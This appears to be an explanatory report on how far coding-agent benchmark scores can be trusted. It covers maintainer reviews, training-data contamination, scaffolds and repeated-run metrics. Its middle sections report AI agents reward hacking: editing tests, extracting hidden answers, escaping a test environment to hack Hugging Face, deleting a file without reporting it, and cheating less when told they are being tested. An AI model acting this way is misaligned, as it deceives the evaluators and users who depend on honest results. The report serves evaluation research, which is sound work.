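Maintainers may reject a patch that behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the most direct test of this. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, a tool for testing Python code. These three projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

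METR tried to keep the reviews close to normal practice. It placed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they had been when the issue was open, and asked the maintainers to accept each one or request changes and give the main reason. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. METR acknowledges that they might have guessed from the style of the code, or recognised a human fix because their project had used it. The conditions favoured the models because METR removed debugging files that the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require.

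The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, even though their projects had already merged all of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over small points on which reviewers differ. The projects' standards may also have changed since then.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged, so they will have turned down some good work by agents too. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, its normalised rate is 34/68 = 50%, so its patches are accepted half as often as the human patches. The pass rate on the hidden tests needs no correction, because all the human patches pass them. METR counted any patch that failed the tests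 as rejected.

The models' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below their pass rate before normalising, and 24.2 points below it (standard error 2.7) afterwards. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 added 10.7 points, so it must have been about 23% before normalising, and the average pass rate about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after normalising. METR says that "roughly half" of the passing patches would not be merged, but on these averages the normalised share is nearer 40%.

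METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the correction itself. With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. The normalised gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and about 30 at the upper end. The size of the gap is uncertain, but it's hard to attribute the gap to fussy reviewers.

The maintainers refused patches for three main reasons. Some patches had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Some broke other code in the project, and some didn't solve the problem in the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that this last kind of failure accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals. This fits the evidence from strengthened tests, which also found patches that had passed the hidden tests without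 fixing the bug.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the failures shifted from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

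METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but it regards this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, found that a flat line fitted METR's acceptance rates better than steady growth did, and concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models with wide error bars can't support such a strong conclusion, and the drop in functional failures and then in quality problems suggests that the patches were improving even when few more of them were accepted.

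Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the first review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study used a single scaffold and three projects, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they would usually run. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, commented that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even large gaps close quickly.

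### METR's earlier comparison

Seven months earlier, METR had run a smaller version of this study, reported in its *Research Update* (2025). It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI affects experienced developers' speed, and had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Across repeated runs, the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the 15 patches could be merged without changes.

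Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. None of those four was mergeable, but with so small a sample, the true share of passing patches that are mergeable could still be as high as 60%. The faults that the staff found are more informative. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core of the task wrong.

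One of the four added a function for cutting up text without splitting emoji and other symbols that a computer stores as several characters. It did exactly what the human version did, but the agent had rewritten something the library already provided, added unnecessary checks, and skimped on tests and documentation. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems, and 26 minutes to fix the average passing patch. On those rough estimates, the agent would still have saved most of the work.

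The earlier study applied a stricter standard than the later one, in which the maintainers ignored missing tests. Its changes also averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the later study's human patches. METR's staff reviewed the changes themselves, so the earlier study is weaker evidence of what maintainers would accept.

### Why METR found so few unfair rejections

To justify counting every failed test as a refusal, METR had its maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that failed the tests but that the maintainers would have accepted. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that 82 tasks in the same benchmark had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. The two findings come from different samples and answer different questions, so they need not conflict.

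OpenAI looked for faults where they were likely, in tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR used a non-random set of patches left over from a pilot and a later check, all from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. OpenAI's two examples came from pylint and SymPy, which have 10 and 75 tasks in Verified by the programmer Simon Willison's count. METR's study included neither project, so the examples could not have appeared in its sample. The sample is also so small that a result of one in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

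The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests would reject some correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. Even an unfair test is right to reject a patch that doesn't work. When the tests reject a patch that does work, it adds to METR's count only if the maintainers also like the code, and they accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed. They would probably have refused many working patches among those that failed, so the one in 27 understates how often the tests rejected working code.

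Faulty tasks can also make up a larger share of a stronger agent's failures. GPT-4o scored 33.2% and failed 334 tasks, so the 82 faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. An agent that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and most of those could be faulty. METR's assumption that a failed test means a bad patch was therefore fairly safe for the models of 2024, but it becomes less safe as models improve. The assumption made little difference to METR's own results, which were almost unchanged by a correction based on the one in 27.

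### Merge decisions outside the benchmarks

Agents also send pull requests to working projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by Devin, with 953 by people in the same five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's, but many of the people could merge their own work. Somebody other than the author merged 39% of the agents' requests and 35% of the people's. These similar rates don't prove that the work was equally good, because somebody other than the author approved 53% of the people's requests and only 35% of the agents'.

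A working project can also reject a pull request for reasons that have little to do with the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 pull requests that agents had written and people had reviewed, and read 717 of them closely. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% came from the way the project organised its work, and the rest had no visible explanation. Raw merge rates are therefore a poor substitute for a study like METR's, in which reviewers had to judge the patch and give a reason.

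Some benchmark designers have tried to include maintainers' judgement in the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark of 150 real issues that grades each patch with hidden tests and a rubric, a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance. The rubric covers the code's behaviour, its tidiness and whether it follows the project's conventions. A patch passes only if it has no faults that would lead a maintainer to block it. Cognition, which makes both the benchmark and Devin, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark's graders wrongly accept patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's. It also reported in June 2026 that the most capable models still struggled to meet this standard.

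## Answers seen in training and shortcuts around the task

An agent can pass a benchmark task without working out the answer. The benchmark's problems or solutions may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall the answer. An agent can also find the answer during the test or satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers usually call cheating or reward hacking.

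SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because every task is an old issue with a public fix. AI companies train their models on public code from GitHub, which holds the pull request that fixed each bug, the discussion around it and often the release notes. Later versions of each project also contain the repaired code, so a model can learn a fix from Django's source, for example, without seeing the benchmark.

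When a company gives an agent a bug in its own software, the agent has no published fix to remember, so a score partly due to memory overstates how well the agent would do there. Memory helps most when a hidden test checks for something the issue leaves out, because skill alone can't supply it. Familiarity with a project is less clear-cut. An engineer who has worked on Django for years also knows where everything is, and nobody would call that cheating, but that knowledge doesn't help with a company's private code.

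### Asking models for what they should not know

One way to detect contamination is to withhold information a model would need and see whether it can answer anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models saw no code or list of files, and the projects used in the Verified tasks average 764 Python files. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. On similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, such as pandas and PyTorch, the best accuracy was 53%.

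Some of these files are easy to guess, and about a quarter of the issues in each group reveal the file's location. The gap remained when the researchers left those issues out. But they don't report how many files the seven outside projects contain, and the right file is harder to guess in a bigger project. A comparison within SWE-bench's own 12 projects avoids this problem. Accuracy there was also lower on more recent issues, although the paper gives different figures for the drop in its text and its chart.

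Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of runs of five consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) that matched the repaired code. For Claude Opus 4, this share was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. The difference is hard to explain unless the model had memorized some of the code.

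In their last test, the researchers gave the models only the lines just before the part that the fix had changed and asked them to continue the code. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model. This is limited evidence that they saw the fixes in training, because about a third of the gold patches change only one or two lines, some of which a good programmer could guess, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on newer code.

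OpenAI questioned models more persistently. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and had it spend 15 turns trying to get another model to reveal what it had memorized. GPT-5 could change its approach after every answer. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models questioned, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

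One of these tasks was django-11451, the issue about a login function that queries the database when the username is missing. From the task's ID and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that the fix added, including the check for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash produced the issue and the fix for another Django task from little more than its ID. OpenAI's example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model quoted a comment and several lines of astropy's code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from an earlier version of astropy without seeing the fix.

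OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The release notes for Django 4.1 list the parameter, but an engineer fixing the issue at the time couldn't have read them because that version was still in development.

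### How many points come from memory

These results show that models have seen some of the tasks, but not how far scores would fall if they hadn't, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. Models also fail some tasks whose fixes they have seen. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 such tasks that the ten leading entries on the Verified leaderboard kept failing. The agents failed to locate the faulty code in 16 of them.

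The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of Verified, so remembering their answers can have added at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. It added less if the model guessed some of the missing details. But memory may also have helped with the fair tasks, and OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks showed strong signs of contamination.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live supply the recent issues this requires. A lower score on the later tasks suggests that memory helped with the earlier ones. It could also mean that the later tasks are harder or come from less familiar projects.

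Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reduced this problem by disguising the old tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the functions within each file, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Whenever they changed code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

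The disguise lowered four models' scores on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them more than any other single change. The researchers then disguised a set of SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the models. The agents needed more steps on these, but their scores held steady, so the drop on Verified probably wasn't just because the disguise made the tasks harder.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the effect in points, but it measures familiarity in general, not just memory of the fixes. Renaming also keeps agents from using ordinary knowledge of how Django is organised, and more than 80% of their extra steps went into finding their way around the code. On the other hand, a model might still recognise a disguised bug and remember its fix. The study also left out the highest-scoring models, which may depend on familiarity more or less than the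 four it tested. Subtracting 14 points would leave most of the rise on Verified from 33% in 2024 to 95% in June 2026, but many competing models are separated by less than that.

### Answers and loopholes found during the test

Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) recounts an early study by Aleithan and colleagues, in which the issue contained the complete solution for about a third of the 251 patches examined. An engineer might get that help too, but wouldn't have access to future fixes. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents could find such fixes in their copies of the projects, which included records of later changes.

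CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs for this and other shortcuts. It used a language model to read these records of everything an agent did, and people checked the successful cases. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes, but never at the fix for its own task. OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks with the help of newer code it found online. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the issue. CAISI found no successful cheating on Verified by GPT-5 or DeepSeek's R1.

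Five tasks make up one percentage point of a score, so cheating hardly affected these scores unless the search missed a lot of it. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were more common. For example, all five models edited test files on at least one task, but this didn't raise their scores because the grader restores the original tests.

One of METR's main measures of a model is its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR estimates the model would succeed half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model had extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

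| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

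Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also tried to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it studied tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests, although nobody had prompted them to. The cheating rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks it depends substantially on how developers train a model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

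Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

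Gray Swan's cheating rates cover more than attempts to fool a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The rates therefore indicate how readily agents take improper shortcuts, and they can't be subtracted from a benchmark score. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others gets a rate of 4%, so a different choice of scenarios could easily change the order of the models with the lowest rates, but it would be unlikely to close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

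Some models may also cheat less when they detect that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same change lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. If the effect is general, though, measured cheating rates for the newest models will be too low.

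### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy result. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. A benchmark fails this condition if a model can solve a task by remembering a fix it saw in training. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A benchmark fails this condition if a wrong patch passes the hidden tests.

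Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, adding a section on reporting results. They advise designers to clear away anything left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and investigate odd results, such as an agent succeeding only on the hard tasks. For graders, they recommend having people check the tests and making sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some of the resulting errors were very large.

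| Benchmark | What agents do | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | An agent can score 100% without completing any |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Scores are 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Scores are 5.2% too high |

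τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing passes these tasks without knowing any of the airline's rules, and its 38% beat the 35% of an agent that used GPT-4o.

A useless agent could score the 100% and the 38%, so these figures don't show how much the flaws helped the agents that people had tested. The KernelBench figure is closer to a measure of real score inflation, because the benchmark's tests were too weak to catch incorrect code. But an agent that looks for shortcuts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, can exploit such flaws and inflate its score.

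Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still in development that asks agents to exploit known security flaws. This reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### What the remedies cost

Private tasks are the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI recommends them and had experts write new ones for GDPval, its benchmark of office work, but it acknowledges that the approach is "resource-intensive". Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers discovered many of the wrong verdicts in Verified because they could read its tasks and tests. Similar faults in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years.

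If a benchmark has to be public, OpenAI advises its designers to password-protect the files and model developers to respect canary strings, unique markers that let them filter a file out of training data. Neither measure removes the original fix from GitHub. OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, which uses licences meant to deter training on its code, than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from Pro.

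Fresh tasks can stay open to inspection, but they are fresh only for models whose training data ends before the issue was fixed, so designers must keep finding more. Chen and colleagues consider the existing collections too small and too narrow to represent the variety of real issues. CAISI points out that even with fresh tasks, an agent can cheat during the test by finding a solution online, including one that appeared after the model's release.

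Designers can close that route by cutting off internet access, and they can remove later changes from a project's records. These measures are fairly easy, but they work only against loopholes that somebody has thought of. Reviewing transcripts can reveal unexpected ones. AISI uses a language model to flag suspicious behaviour, and its staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It warns that this slows its work when evaluators may be under pressure to move quickly.

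Asking the agents whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute. The models that AISI questioned didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which assessed its own benchmark against the checklist, uses other agents for much of the review. One calculates the scores, and another inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers compared the second agent's verdicts with human judgements. That comparison also takes staff time, but less than reading every transcript.

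Even a perfect review would not have given METR a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could not have shown whether the model could do those tasks without exploiting the loopholes. To find that out, METR would have had to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

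## Repeated attempts, surrounding software and cost

Rerunning a benchmark can change an agent's score even if the agent and tasks stay the same. The leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which uses 50 of Verified's 500 tasks, lists two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1, one solving 54% of the tasks and the other 68%. Scores on larger benchmarks vary less, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that ten runs of an unchanged agent on the full Verified set differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

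The budget also affects the score, and GPT-5 scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro under a $2 limit. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit on the test computer can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A benchmark score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and the number of tries, although leaderboards often list only the model.

### The same model in different scaffolds

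*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of 39 tasks (94.9%) in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, it solved only 20 (51.3%) in CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Testing only in CORE-Agent would have made Claude look almost twice as good, but GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Claude when each model ran in its maker's scaffold.

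Most gaps are smaller. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Most comparisons of this kind run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

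In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated the scaffold's effect from run-to-run variation by also rerunning the same combinations of model and scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take more than an hour, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, but so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best.

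They did find real effects for particular pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on Verified's remaining tasks, probably because the model sometimes hit the length limit for a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and nearly all the runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 long tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the other tasks.

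Two other studies of recent models also found that scores depend on the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain. The researchers also ran three other models in three scaffolds each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. A company's own scaffold isn't necessarily the best one for its model. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks on software for running AI models, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent.

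Scaffolds affect cost more consistently than they affect scores. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points. One reason is that a scaffold resends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Scaffolds also differ in how much earlier work they resend and how many steps the model takes, so the one with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

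### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k and pass^k are two common ways to score repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for its customer-service tasks, is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on five candidate fixes and keep one that works. An airline needs something closer to pass^k, because its agent has to issue the correct refund on the first try.

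Researchers estimate both by running each task n times, where n is at least k, and counting the c successes:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. No pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64% for pass^2, which is too high because squaring in effect also pairs each run with itself.

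If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that five tries all fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The half-life model of long tasks similarly multiplies the chances of success for the successive parts of a single job.

An average of 80% across a benchmark doesn't justify this calculation, because repeated attempts at the same task share its difficulty. The agent might have an 80% chance of success on each task, or it might always succeed on 80 tasks in 100 and always fail the other 20.

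| | Each task succeeds 80% of the time | 80 tasks always succeed, 20 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five tries | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five tries | 33% | 80% |

The first agent is useful where a program can easily check the result, since another try will usually correct a failure. It would be a poor choice for unattended work. More tries don't help the second agent, but a user who learns which kinds of task it can do can give it those tasks with little supervision. Telling the two agents apart requires repeated runs, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to separate the tasks an agent solves every time from those it solves only sometimes.

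Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded 61% of the time on one try and 25% of the time on eight in a row. If every task had a 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only 1.9% of the time, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks dependably and others badly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule. If p is the success rate on a task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ across tasks, which is never less than (average p)ᵏ. The two are equal only when every task has the same success rate, and the gap grows as the rates spread out.

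### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Running each evaluation several times is expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks and still had to rely on single runs for most of their results. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web use, scientific research and customer service, with more than one scaffold on some of them. Their software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. It also recorded each model's actions and costs.

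Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive run was the most accurate on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, although their scores were two points apart. Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, but the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper. On the 50-task version of Verified, the specialized scaffolds won 11 comparisons and lost one.

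Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting. They describe this in their abstract as more effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties, and many of the small drops could be chance because they come from single runs. For the Claude models, the "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Extra effort therefore did not reliably improve accuracy for the models of 2025, but there is only weak evidence that it lowered accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues found a slight rise for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, from 36 of 39 tasks at the lowest of four settings to 38 at the highest, which could also be chance.

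The recorded runs showed differences that accuracy scores don't measure. An agent that declines to answer and one that books a flight with the wrong credit card both score zero, but somebody has to correct the second agent's mistake.

### Consistency across runs and rewordings

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable agents are, separately from how often they succeed. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require web searches and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times with identical instructions. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as the format of dates.

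They score the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The first agent in the table above would score 0.36, and the second would score 1, even though it fails a fifth of its tasks.

Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when a customer's request was worded differently, a serious weakness in customer service because companies can't control how customers word their requests.

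The overall reliability score probably makes progress look slower than it was for users. An agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route or with a different number of tokens, which many users wouldn't mind. The score also includes the tests with broken tools and changed formats, where most models already did so well that they had little room to improve. The low consistency of outcomes is harder to dismiss, but the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leading models.

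Consistency has to rise once accuracy is high enough. An agent that succeeds in 93% of its runs can't score below 0.74 on the formula above, however its failures are distributed. Five OpenAI models averaged a 93% success rate when Nadgir and colleagues gave each of them five more runs on CORE-Bench, and the most accurate model was also the most consistent. But the agents' stated confidence averaged only 32% and distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models, especially Claude, state confidence levels closer to their real success rates, but that on GAIA those levels had become no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Users therefore can't safely check only the results for which an agent reports low confidence.

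### When delegation saves time

Somebody usually has to check an agent's work, and the time this takes can outweigh the time the agent saves. Suppose a person could do a task in T minutes, and an agent succeeds with probability p. The person spends I minutes writing instructions and R minutes reviewing the result. If the agent has failed, the person spends F minutes trying to repair its work, then gives up and does the task by hand. On average, delegation saves time only if

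p × T > I + R + (1 − p) × F

The left side is the expected time saved, and the right side is the expected time spent on instructions, review and failed repairs. For example, an hour-long task might have an 80% success rate and need 5 minutes of instructions, 15 minutes of review and, if the agent fails, 10 minutes of failed repair. The expected saving is 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes and the expected time spent is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 minutes, so delegation saves 26 minutes on average. Delegation wastes time if the success rate falls below about 43%, or if the task would have taken only 20 minutes by hand, because the expected saving is then only 16 minutes.

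The agent's own fee is often small by comparison. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents per attempt on the 45 long tasks. If its failures were independent, the person could ask for another attempt instead of repairing a failed one, then review the new result. At an 80% success rate, this takes 1.25 attempts on average, so instructions and reviews take about 24 minutes and the saving rises to 36 minutes. If the agent always fails on certain tasks, asking again only adds reviews. But someone who knew exactly which 80 tasks in 100 it always solves could delegate those without any review, saving 55 minutes on each, or an average of 44 minutes per task across all 100.

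These times are illustrative, and the real balance depends on the work. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproducing the results of published papers finished about twice as fast with an agent's help.

The inequality also assumes that review catches every failure. If one delegated task in 20 has a fault that review misses and that later takes eight hours to fix, this adds an average of 24 minutes per task, which almost cancels the 26 minutes saved in the first example. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to a programmer, but if a customer-service agent that issues refunds on its own failed as often, each failure would mean a wrong payment or an angry customer.

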